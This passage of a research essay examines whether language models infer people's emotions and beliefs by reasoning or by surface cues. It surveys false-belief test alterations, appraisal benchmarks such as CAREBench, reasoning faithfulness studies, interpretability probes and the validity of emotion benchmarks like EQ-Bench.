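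The theory's labels for those stories help explain the gap. A person who expected to be safe and is safe counts as "relieved", while a person who is safe but didn't expect to be counts as "surprised". In everyday use, "relieved" suits the second person at least as well, because someone who never doubted their safety has little to be relieved about.

Yeo and Jaidka didn't put their questions to people, so nobody knows whether the models' 52% to 58% is poor. It would show a serious weakness if people agreed with the key 90% of the time, but would match human performance if they agreed about 55% of the time. The 41% human score isn't directly comparable, because the two studies used different appraisals and emotions, but it shows that people can score surprisingly low against a theory-based key. Human answers to the new stories would not have been hard to get, since Houlihan and colleagues had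 already collected people's predictions for players of the same game.

An answer key based on people's judgments has its own bias. If most people also expect anger whenever they read the word "unfair", a model that follows this heuristic will match them and be marked correct. This kind of key tests whether a model judges as people do, while a key based on a theory tests whether the model applies that theory correctly.

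The two studies also tested different models. Gandhi and colleagues tested three large commercial models, while Yeo and Jaidka tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and o3-mini, a small model built for other kinds of problem. The large models might have done better on the Prisoner's Dilemma as well.

Amy's story states what she wants and what she gets, and most of its combinations describe ordinary situations. Yeo and Jaidka combined every outcome with every opinion about it, which produces some strange characters, such as a man who wins everything by cheating and thinks the outcome is unfair. Strange combinations help detect heuristics, but their expected answers also most need checking against human judgments.

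Testing both sets of models on both sets of stories, with human answers for every story, would show how much each difference between the studies matters. The findings so far conflict less than the conclusions do. Both studies found that models respond to stated facts about a person and that they handle some appraisals badly.

### Small changes to false-belief stories

Researchers had already debated a similar question about beliefs. In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models passed false-belief tasks, such as the Sally–Anne task, about as well as nine-year-olds. He argued that either the models had theory of mind or the standard tests didn't measure it.

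Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed a few details in two of Kosinski's stories. In the original version of one, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the label. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box. Each change below should alter the answer, but GPT-3.5 still gave the original one.

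| Change to the story | Probability of the original answer (%) |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 |
| Sam can't read | 98 |
| A friend she trusts has told her about the popcorn | 97 |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94 |
| The cat is on the basket, then on the box | 97 |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 |

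GPT-3.5's answer also depended on the wording of the prompt. With the transparent bag, it completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate". When the text instead said that Sam was delighted with her find and loved eating something, "popcorn" was the likelier word, at 58%. Ullman first reported the opposite result for this second ending, then traced the error to an extra space in the story.

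Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplication problems but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. He also expected later models to pass his altered tasks, but thought this wouldn't settle whether they reason about mental states, because developers can train on any published list of exceptions.

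Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes his argument that a few failures don't show what share of tasks a model can solve. He is right about averages, but Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, had applied the same kinds of change across Kosinski's 40 stories. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended hints.

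GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects, but 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on a container rather than in it. An older GPT-3 model scored 67% and 71% on these altered stories. The older model was weaker on the originals and may have named the object's true location more often, so its higher scores don't necessarily show better understanding. GPT-4's scores are consistent with it having learned the standard story so well that it ignored the changes. Shapira and colleagues recommend pairing easy and difficult questions and requiring both answers to be right.

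Another reply is that people fail too. Strachan and colleagues gave such alterations to 757 people, who failed half of them. The researchers also confirmed the GPT models' failures, but couldn't tell whether models and people were following a familiar script or had overlooked a physical fact such as transparency. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find the cause. They concluded that models often miss the step from seeing a transparent container to recognising what is in it. If so, a model might handle beliefs correctly and still get the wrong answer because it misjudged what Sam can see.

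Ullman later accepted part of this criticism. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn that a model can fail a test, as well as pass it, for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Harder items make extra demands, such as physical reasoning or keeping track of more characters, and testers should check these separately. Written stories also create a difficulty that puppet shows don't, because a reader assumes that a writer mentions a label for a reason. However, Hu and colleagues note that models did significantly worse than people on the altered stories, so the fact that people also make mistakes doesn't fully account for the models' errors.

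They attribute much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. It can mean giving the answers that people give, or reaching those answers by the same kind of computation that people use. Kosinski's results are mainly evidence about the first meaning, and Ullman's about the second.

### Reasoning models on the altered stories

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories for seven of Ullman's eight changes and tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a version of Claude on them. Claude scored 100% on the ten questions about five of the changes with reasoning switched on, and 70% with it switched off.

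The two changes that GPT-4 had failed on remained difficult. No model fully solved a question about transparent containers or about objects placed on things, and only GPT-5 earned partial credit. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase while Adu is out. In its reasoning, Claude classified this as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

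De Haan and colleagues suggest that these items require a mental picture of the room. Claude's answer is also easier to defend than its score of zero implies, because Adu still believes the flower is on the chest until he looks around. No people took the new test, so nobody knows how many would agree with the answer key.

De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from another study that are harder to excuse. On reworded Sally–Anne stories, o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, was right in 100% of cases where the character had a false belief but only 36% where the belief was true. GPT-4o, which doesn't do extended reasoning before answering, scored 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. The reasoning model had the higher average, 68% against 59.5%, but it couldn't have got both versions of a pair right more than 36% of the time. A model that assumed every such story was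 about a false belief would make the same kind of mistake.

Pang and colleagues (2025) predicted this kind of error in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to Kosinski. They argue that a model trained on such tasks would infer false beliefs too readily whenever a story has the familiar form. De Haan and colleagues instead attribute the reasoning models' progress to greater robustness. Claude's improvement fits that explanation, but o1-preview's scores fit Pang and colleagues' prediction better. Both sets of results are for models that their developers have since replaced, and scores on these pairs for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find.

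### What correct answers to pairs leave open

If a model answers both versions correctly in many pairs, neither a fixed link from an event to an emotion nor a general preference for twists or cheerful options can explain the result. The model must be using the fact that changed. If it also ignores irrelevant changes, it isn't reacting to every difference in the text.

The model could still be using that fact in a shallow way. In Amy's story, the goal and the outcome name the same two colleges, so a program could check whether the college after "wants" is also the one after "accepted", and choose a pleasant emotion if it is. This rule fails when the story doesn't state the goal. If the story instead says that Amy has spent every weekend caring for her grandmother, who lives near the state college, a reader can guess which college she prefers, but the rule can't be applied because no college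 follows "wants".

Using a language model to fill in the template adds to this worry. Gandhi and colleagues point out that the model doesn't have to infer any emotions to write the parts, and people supplied the final answers, so the model's own answers weren't the standard for scoring. But a language model tends to write typical stories in familiar phrases, which may be easier for models with similar training than a person's account of the same events. High agreement among participants confirms that the stories make sense, but not that they are new to a model. The stories also vary only four kinds of appraisal, while a review that Gandhi and colleagues cite found 47 in the research literature.

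*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tests whether models depend on familiar content, though on questions about cause and effect rather than emotions. It replaces words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with placeholders and leaves the stated probabilities and causal links unchanged, so the right answer stays the same. On questions about the effect of an intervention, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Nine larger models, including some from 2025 and later, lost about 7 points on average.

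Scores dropped much more on two other benchmarks, by up to 30 points for the larger models, but there the method replaced every noun. A sentence like "X1 fell into X2" omits information needed for the answer, so part of that drop doesn't indicate shallow reasoning. Amy's story suits the method better because it explicitly states her goal and the outcome. A tester could replace the colleges with two invented guilds, and a model that reasons from her goal should still identify when she is disappointed.

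## Stated reasons, intermediate judgements and internal representations

A model that recognises Amy's disappointment even when her colleges have invented names must be using her goal somehow, but its answer doesn't show how. To learn more, researchers ask models for the judgements that should come before the emotion, such as whether the person felt in control, and study the reasons models write down. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also examine and alter them while the model processes a story.

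### From an account to an emotion

According to appraisal theory, someone who wants to know what a person feels should first work out how that person sees the event. For a benchmark that covers both steps, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in Britain and the United States. A chatbot asked each writer what had happened, what they had wanted, how it had left them feeling and what else mattered, then joined the answers into an account of about 95 words. The writers then did three tasks:

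1. They explained in their own words how much the event mattered, whether it went as expected, how it helped or hurt them, whether they felt in control, and who or what was responsible.
2. They rated 22 statements about their appraisals, such as "I saw this situation coming", on a five-point scale.
3. They rated how positive and how negative they had felt, and ticked any that applied of ten groups of positive emotions and ten groups of negative ones.

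For 500 of the accounts, five other people and six models read only the account and then did the same tasks from the writer's point of view. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two small models, PsyLLM and EmoLLaMA, that other researchers had fine-tuned on counselling dialogues and emotion data. The writers' own answers were the answer key.

The table gives the error on the 22 ratings, where lower is better, and F1 for the emotions. Per-item F1 compares the labels for each account separately and averages the results.

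| | Rating error | Negative emotions, per-item F1 | Positive emotions, per-item F1 | Positive emotions, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 0.389 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.430 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.395 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| PsyLLM | 0.349 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
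| EmoLLaMA | 0.443 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

Five of the six models beat the readers on negative emotions. Surface cues probably helped, because the chatbot had asked how the event felt and many accounts name the emotion. For example, a fan whose basketball team lost writes of feeling "upset and frustrated".

On positive emotions, every model scored below the readers by per-item F1, but Claude scored slightly above them by macro-F1. This is probably because 544 of the 1,000 writers reported no positive emotion. The readers' high score suggests that correctly listing none earns full marks for an account, in which case a single unfounded positive emotion lowers that score from 1 to 0. Claude's precision and recall imply that it chose "sympathy" about 2.8 times as often as the writers did and "love" about 1.7 times as often, compared with 1.3 and 1.0 for the readers. Claude also missed some positive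 emotions, finding 43% of the cases of hope compared with the readers' 60%, but much of its error seems to come from attributing warm feelings to people who didn't report any.

Claude's appraisal ratings were closer to the writers' than the readers' were on 20 of the 22 statements. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a very dull strategy might do as well. Suppose the writers' ratings of a statement are spread evenly over the five points, and the error is a fraction of the scale's length. Always answering "neither agree nor disagree" then gives an error of:

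√((0.5² + 0.25² + 0² + 0.25² + 0.5²) / 5) ≈ 0.354

This is slightly better than Claude's average and clearly better than the readers'. The real ratings aren't spread evenly, so the exact figure would differ, but this kind of score penalises firm ratings that turn out to be wrong. PsyLLM had the lowest rating error but was among the weakest models at choosing emotions. Sun and colleagues see this as a sign that skill at one step doesn't carry over to the next, but PsyLLM may simply have scored well by giving cautious ratings.

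### Whether models are bad at appraisal reasoning

Sun and colleagues conclude that even the stronger models fall short on appraisal reasoning, meaning the explanations in the first task. They base this partly on scores that compare the wording of each explanation with the writer's. One of these, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Readers, Claude and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same on it, with 0.163, 0.157 and 0.156. EmoLLaMA, the worst model at choosing emotions, scored highest, with 0.175.

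An earlier paper, *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023), gives good reason to distrust such scores. Two trained annotators explained how the writers of Reddit posts about COVID-19 appraised their situations. Their explanations of the same appraisal in the same post had a ROUGE-L of 0.253, compared with 0.261 for explanations of the same appraisal in different posts. ROUGE-L therefore couldn't be used to tell whether two explanations described the same person's thinking.

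Sun and colleagues also had two people evaluate the explanations for 100 accounts. They judged 57% of Claude's and GPT-5.2's explanations consistent with the writer's, compared with 45% of the readers', and all six models did better than the readers. When the evaluators had to choose the single best explanation, they chose the reader's 15.2% of the time and Claude's 14.9%, a difference of about three choices out of 1,000, given five questions per account and two evaluators.

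Agreement between the evaluators was low, with a kappa of 0.25 for consistency and 0.10 for the best explanation. The models also tended to write fuller answers, which were more likely to include something the writer had mentioned. The human evaluation is therefore weak evidence that models explain appraisals better than people do, but it doesn't support the claim that the best models do worse.

One writer described the death of a friend's 96-year-old mother after a long illness. The writer felt "OK" because they were used to death at their age, and later said the event had neither helped nor hurt them. A reader, answering as the writer, said it hurt because someone they knew had died. Claude said it hadn't really hurt the writer personally. The reader gave the usual reaction to a death, while Claude used what the account said about this writer, though the account had stated it plainly.

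### Swapping one person's appraisal for another's

A model can write a sensible explanation and still not use it when choosing an emotion. To test whether appraisals affect models' answers, Sun and colleagues looked for cases where the writer and a reader of the same account disagreed about an appraisal, such as whether the writer was in control. They gave each model the account with the writer's explanation, then with the reader's. If a model uses the explanation, its answers should change in the direction in which the two people differed.

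For Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen, changes in the ratings mostly showed moderate to strong correlations with the differences between people. Llama's and PsyLLM's ratings responded more weakly, and EmoLLaMA's hardly changed, although Llama and PsyLLM had both outperformed the readers on negative emotions. Sun and colleagues infer that some models rely on associations rather than appraisals.

The weak responses may also have a good reason, because the account itself didn't change and a model could have relied on it over a conflicting explanation. The strong responses are ambiguous too, because an explanation such as "it hurt me" is itself an emotional cue. For emotions, the effects were largest for appraisals of how much the event mattered and whether it was good or bad for the person, where such cues are hardest to avoid. A better test would swap only a neutrally worded statement about who was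 responsible. The results do show that a model can predict emotions fairly well without responding much to appraisals.

Someone who reasons about appraisals should also notice where an account leaves room for doubt. Sun and colleagues had the four smaller models rate the same accounts repeatedly and tested whether each model's ratings varied most on the appraisals that readers disagreed about most. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.20, so variation in a model's ratings was a poor guide to disagreement among readers. Giving the models descriptions of the readers' backgrounds and personalities didn't reliably strengthen the correlations.

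### What writing out the reasoning changes

Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, has had inconsistent effects on emotion questions. It generally helped little or not at all on EmoBench, and it made almost no difference when GPT-4o guessed the hidden emotion words in Reddit posts. In the study by Gandhi and colleagues, however, it produced a gain of 6.9 points.

The type of question probably explains much of this. To infer which college Amy wanted, a model has to combine her disappointment with the news of which college accepted her. Writing down one fact keeps it available while the model considers the next. Filling in a missing emotion word involves fewer such steps. On EmoBench, a model that overlooks the twist in a story may argue at greater length for the usual reaction, and a model won't reliably reach a debatable answer, such as "excitement" about climbing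 the stairs, however much it reasons.

In CAREBench, adding a model's own appraisal explanations to the account lowered per-item F1 for negative emotions in all six models, from 0.63 to 0.53 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.64 to 0.58 for Claude. Most models' appraisal ratings also became less accurate. Sun and colleagues noticed that the explanations often exaggerated. One parent, whose family trip to Disneyland fell through when the airline cancelled the flight, explained that it had "mattered a lot", while Claude's version included "I'd never felt so helpless". Adding that sentence to the account could make the model more likely to choose despair.

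This differs from ordinary chain of thought because the researchers put the explanation, written in the first person, alongside the account in the description of the writer's situation. The model could easily have mistaken its own guess for the writer's testimony, whereas a model reasoning towards an answer can reconsider a guess. The team had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning because a pilot study found no significant benefit from it. The losses therefore show only that models' guesses about appraisals can mislead them when presented as facts, not that reasoning before answering does harm.

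Adding the writer's own explanations made every model's appraisal ratings more accurate, though per-item F1 for emotions hardly changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that models can use good appraisal reasoning but have limited ability to produce it. But the writers knew things that no reader could have inferred. In one account, a friend has to have her dog put to sleep, and only the writer's explanation mentions that the dog was 14. Adding the readers' explanations would be a fairer comparison, since readers saw only what the models saw. If those helped and the models' own did not, that would be clearer evidence that the models' reasoning is at fault.

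### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

A model that reads about the rejected applicant might write, "She wanted the job, so she is sad." It could write the same sentence whether it inferred her sadness from what she wanted or chose "sad" as soon as it read about the rejection and then added a suitable reason.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, produced both kinds of behaviour in very small models trained only on arithmetic. Each training example has a problem, an intermediate step and an answer:

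2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The numbers wrap around at 97, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so −1 becomes 96. Replacing the 18 with 30 tests whether a model uses the written step. The model now answers 11 if it works from that step, but still answers 96 if it computes the answer directly from the problem.

The models learned to use the step when the training examples were free of errors. When the researchers put random errors into enough of the steps, the models still wrote the steps out but learned to ignore them, presumably because the original problem had become the better guide to the answer. People's explanations of their feelings are often unreliable too, so large language models might have learned from ordinary text to write such explanations without using them. This is speculation, and an experiment with three-layer networks can't confirm it.

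In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) used a related method to test 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in fields such as mathematics, medicine and law. They inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. To count as faithful, the reasoning and the answer had to support the same conclusion as each other, both with and without the inserted argument, unless the model explicitly explained why it had changed its conclusion. The inserted argument also had to change the model's later reasoning or its answer. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because their parts contradicted one another. A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its faithfulness.

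A model that silently ignored the planted error and gave the right answer failed the test, though many users would be happy with that answer. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of all written reasons are false. None of the problems were about emotions. Unfaithful outputs were less common in law and in reviews of research papers than in mathematics and programming. Questions about feelings probably have more in common with law and paper reviews, but that is a guess.

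The same method would work for the rejected applicant if the story left open whether she wanted the job. A tester could insert "She had only applied to please her parents" into the model's reasoning and see whether the answer changed from sadness to relief. If the story said that she wanted the job, a model would be right to ignore the inserted sentence. Outsiders can run this test most easily on open models, because companies often prevent people from editing the reasoning of closed ones.

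### Looking inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each word or part of a word, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from 2024, has 16 layers with 2,048 of these numbers per word. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from them. A probe for sadness could have the form:

sadness score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈x₂₀₄₈ + b

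Here the x's are the activations. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for sad stories and low for others, then test the formula on new stories. If it works, the activations contain information about sadness. The weights also define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the sadness score.

A probe may detect information that the model does not use, such as the day of the applicant's interview, so researchers also intervene on activations and observe whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they copy activations from one story into the model while it processes another. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations. In a knockout, they set some activations to zero.

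*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The study used about 6,800 short descriptions of events, such as "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" (pride), along with the writers' own emotion labels and appraisals. Choosing from 13 options, the models matched the writer's label about 40% of the time or more, while other people matched it about 50% of the time.

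The team analysed only the items on which a model agreed with the writer. This makes it easier to study how a model reaches a right answer, but it probably excludes many of the people who reacted unusually, for whom following a common association would give the wrong answer.

In all ten models, probes for emotion reached nearly their full accuracy by the middle layers. Copying the output of a few middle layers from one description to another often transferred the emotion. In a control where Llama 3.2 1B had to give the first word of the text instead of the emotion, the final layers mattered most. The middle layers therefore seem to do something that matters for inferring emotions but isn't needed for every question in that format.

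Keeman used knockouts to compare texts that contain emotion words with stories that don't. The knockouts switched off a layer's attention, the part that gathers information from other words. In the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, switching off attention in one layer reduced accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on stories without them. Only one attention layer was critical for the texts with emotion words, compared with about a dozen for the stories without them. Emotion words seem to give this model a shorter route to the answer, which is about the most direct evidence so far of a surface cue at work inside a model. In models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, few single layers were critical for either kind of text.

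Keeman also copied activations from texts with emotion words into the model's processing of stories without them. This succeeded in at most seven of eight cases when the text and story had the same emotion, and in all 17 when their emotions differed. He concludes that the copied activations carried only a general signal that something emotional was happening, which helped the model identify the story's own emotion. But the paper also defines success as a shift towards the text's emotion. By that definition, the 17 successes would mean that the specific emotion transferred, so the result can't support his conclusion until it is clear which outcome he counted as success.

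### Changing an appraisal inside a model

Tak and colleagues then tested appraisals directly. They trained a probe for each appraisal, such as how pleasant an event was or how much someone else had caused it. They removed from each probe's direction whatever it shared with the other appraisals. Then they added or subtracted the result from the activations in layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B and recorded which emotion the model inferred.

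The answers mostly changed as appraisal theory predicts. Increasing the signal that someone else was responsible made anger more common, and decreasing it made guilt more common. Increasing the signal for pleasantness led to more joy and pride, and decreasing it led to more sadness, guilt and anger. Making the same changes in earlier layers produced psychologically implausible results, and making them in later layers had no effect.

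The paper gives conflicting results for increasing pleasantness and the other person's responsibility together. The main text reports an increase in pride but no increase in joy, while the figure caption reports an increase in joy. More joy would fit the theory better, because people usually feel proud of things they are responsible for themselves.

These results show that a signal related to appraisals can affect the inferred emotion, but not that the model normally infers the emotion from the appraisal, because the directions for appraisals and emotions may overlap. For example, suppose a model has only two activations, and joy has the direction (1, 1) while pleasantness has the direction (1, 0). Adding 2 × (1, 0) to the activations raises the joy score by 2, even if the model never uses pleasantness to infer joy.

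Tak and colleagues removed the overlap between appraisals, but not between appraisals and emotions. In their measurements, emotion and appraisal directions are related in the expected ways in early layers and become almost unrelated only by the last layer. They acknowledge that appraisals might merely correlate with emotions inside the model, or that the emotion might come first.

### Emotion concepts in context

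Other researchers have studied how models represent emotions without asking about appraisals. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found directions for emotions in small open models by having them process neutral sentences rewritten to express different feelings. The directions were similar across eight datasets in several languages, from English tweets to German plays. But probes that used them predicted the labels of human-written texts with an average accuracy of only 39% to 47%, so a stable direction for an emotion is evidently not enough to identify it reliably. It is hard to say how poor this accuracy is, because some of the labels may be wrong and the datasets use different sets of labels.

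In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model that their employer, Anthropic, released in 2025. They had the model write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, and averaged its activations for each emotion to get a direction for that emotion. Much of the study is about how these directions influence the model's own behaviour, but several experiments bear on how the model represents people's feelings.

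In one example from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user writes that they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol (paracetamol) and have no pain left. The two versions of the message differ only in the dose, 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg. In the model's later layers, the signal for "terrified" was stronger with the dangerous dose. Because all the other words are the same, the model must have processed what the number means in this context, which a list of emotion words couldn't do. But the user isn't terrified, and Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the signal reflects the model's assessment of the situation, not the feeling the user expressed. Treating the signal as the user's own feeling would therefore give the wrong answer.

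Negation produced a similar change between layers. Early layers responded to the emotion word in much the same way whether the sentence said someone felt the emotion or didn't. In later layers, the signal almost disappeared when the sentence denied the emotion. At least in this model, then, only the early layers show the simplest failure of a rule that looks up single words, which is to ignore negation.

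Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 texts in which two people feel different emotions. When a later sentence mentioned the first person again, the signal for that person's emotion returned in later layers, while the signal for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had kept track of who felt what, which is necessary for reasoning about stories with more than one character. But the texts stated both emotions, so the model didn't have to infer either one from what the person wanted or believed.

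Another of their experiments shows that a probe's high accuracy can be misleading evidence that a model represents characters' hidden emotions. The team wanted to find a signal for what a character feels even when the character doesn't show it, so they trained a probe on dialogues and tested it on others they had set aside. For characters who were hiding their feelings, the probe picked the right emotion from 15 options 76% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But when the team searched a large collection of ordinary documents for the passages with the strongest signals, those passages had little discernible emotional content. The probe had probably learned peculiarities of the dialogues.

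### What would count as an internal appraisal step

In an appraisal step, the model works out something about the person and uses it to infer the emotion. A probe can be accurate without having found such a step. It may rely on peculiarities of its training texts, or detect the emotion rather than the appraisal, since pleasant events and joy usually occur together. It may also combine separate facts that the model never combined. Even if the probe has none of these problems, the model may have the information but not use it to infer the emotion.

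The example of the rejected applicant can be used for a stricter test. Suppose researchers have found a signal in the model that seems to represent whether she wanted the job. If the model uses that signal as her goal, strengthening it should make the model predict that she is happier if she got the job and sadder if she didn't. Strengthening a general signal for sadness would make the model predict that she is sadder in both cases.

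| What happened | Strengthen "she wanted the job" | Strengthen "sadness" |
|---|---|---|
| The company rejected her | Sadder | Sadder |
| The company hired her | Happier | Sadder |

This pattern would rule out the overlap in the two-number example, because one fixed direction can't point towards both sadness and happiness. The model would have to combine the signal with the outcome. Tak and colleagues measured how an appraisal signal affected the mix of emotions across all their descriptions, so we can't tell from their results whether the signal's effect depends on the outcome in this way.

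Researchers could also block the signal by holding it at its original value when they change the story from "she wanted the job" to "she didn't want the job". If the model still switched from sadness to relief, it must have used the new sentence without relying on that signal. The researchers would have to hold only the part of the activations that represents what she wanted, because copying all the activations for that sentence from the first story would amount to putting the old sentence back. They would also have to check that the model could still answer unrelated questions, such as who had interviewed her.

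The signal should also be present when the story never says what the applicant wants. For example, it should be stronger if she spent three weeks preparing for the interview than if she applied by accident. If it isn't, the signal may represent the word "wanted" rather than the goal.

Nobody seems to have published a test of emotion inference that meets all these conditions. Results from such a test would be much stronger evidence than a correct answer or a plausible explanation, though only for the model and the kinds of story tested. They would not persuade people who think no combination of learned associations can amount to reasoning, but for most others they would answer the main question, which is whether the model infers a person's emotion from its estimate of what the person wants. Outsiders could already attempt this test on open models, but they would need the developer's help for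 closed ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

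## What follows for evaluating language models

Most people who choose a language model cannot inspect its activations and have only a benchmark score. Whether it matters how the model reached that score depends on what it will be used for.

Suppose a shop wants to find the angry messages among 10,000 customer messages. It labels 500 by hand, and a language model finds 90% of the angry ones in that sample with few false alarms. If the other messages resemble those 500, the shop can expect roughly the same accuracy on them. It doesn't need to know whether the model relied on words like "furious" or worked out what each customer had expected. It would need to test the model again if the messages changed, such as when it started selling in a country where people complain more politely.

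Advising one person is different, because being right on average doesn't help someone whose reaction is unusual. Suppose a user writes: "I didn't get the promotion. My boss talked me into applying, and it would have meant giving up teaching. Now I have to tell my wife, who was counting on the money."

A model that relies on the usual association between a missed promotion and disappointment responds with sympathy, reassurance that one setback doesn't define a career, and a suggestion to ask for feedback and apply again next year.

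A model that reasons about this user starts from what they wanted. They had to be talked into applying, and taking the job would have meant giving up work they seem to enjoy, so they may well be relieved. But they expect their wife to be disappointed, so they probably dread telling her. The model replies that breaking the news sounds harder than missing out on the job, asks whether that's right, and offers to help them plan what to say.

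The first reply is kind and would suit most people who miss a promotion. Here it encourages the user to try again for a job they probably didn't want, and it ignores the problem they raised. However, a model that always asked people how they felt before giving advice could avoid this mistake without any inference, so one good reply doesn't prove that a model is reasoning.

### Three kinds of validity

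A score can guide such a choice only if it is evidence about the right ability. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks, and found that only 53% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of such evidence, three of which are especially useful for emotion benchmarks:

- Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other tests of the same ability. Two emotion benchmarks should put models in a similar order.
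- Discriminant validity means that a test doesn't agree too closely with tests of other abilities. If an emotion benchmark ranks models exactly as a chemistry exam does, it may not be measuring anything specific to emotion.
- Predictive validity means that scores predict performance outside the test. Models that do well on an emotion benchmark should, for instance, write better replies to people who are upset.

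### EQ-Bench and general knowledge

*EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) reports enough scores to check both convergent and discriminant validity. In each of its 60 questions, the model being tested reads a dialogue written by GPT-4 and rates from 0 to 10 how strongly one character would feel each of four emotions. In one dialogue, Cecilia tells an art critic, Brandon, that he treats art like a body on an autopsy table, and the model rates how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon would feel.

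Suppose it answers 6, 0, 7 and 7. The scoring program rescales these ratings to add up to 10, which gives 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5, and compares them with the answer key of 1, 0, 4 and 5:

score = 10 − (2 + 0 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 6

The key is Paech's own reading of the dialogue, and nobody gave the test to a group of people for comparison.

The obvious way to check EQ-Bench's convergent validity is to compare it with SECEU, an earlier test with a similar format and an answer key based on crowd averages. Paech lists both scores for nine models, and their correlation is only 0.22 (or 0.29 if two OpenAI models' scores were swapped by mistake, as another table in the paper suggests). With only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. Paech blames SECEU, which put Curie, an early and weak OpenAI model, above the human average. That may be right, but disagreement with a faulty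 test isn't evidence that EQ-Bench is valid.

Across 16 models, scores on the emotion test had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a test of some 14,000 questions on many subjects, so the two sets of scores share about 94% of their variance. The emotion test therefore agreed much better with a general knowledge test than with another emotion test, the opposite of what one would hope for.

Paech, who designed EQ-Bench as a quick indicator of "broad intelligence", sees the correlation as a success. Understanding a tense dialogue plausibly draws on many of the same abilities as answering other difficult questions. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) object in *AttuneBench* that such a strong correlation makes it unclear whether the test isolates emotional intelligence.

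I don't think the 0.97 correlation between EQ-Bench and MMLU settles the matter. Among children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but a vocabulary test doesn't measure height. Similarly, larger models with more training tend to be better at everything, and Paech's 16 models ranged from very weak to the best of 2023. Among the six that scored between 43 and 53 on EQ-Bench, the correlation with MMLU is only about 0.28. Six models are too few for a reliable figure, but the drop suggests that much of the 0.97 comes from comparing very weak models with very strong ones.

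In 2023, a model's EQ-Bench score added little information to its MMLU score, so a high EQ-Bench score was poor evidence of any special skill with emotions. Researchers could easily test this further by asking models factual questions about the same dialogues, such as who criticised whom and why. If models' scores on those questions predicted their emotion ratings almost perfectly, EQ-Bench would mostly be a test of reading comprehension.

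### Test scores and replies to users

To check a benchmark's predictive validity, evaluators need to know how the same models behave when they talk to people. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* presents FACET, a test that includes both questions with a right answer and messages to which a model has to write a reply. A judge compared pairs of replies, and the team converted the wins and losses into chess-style ratings.

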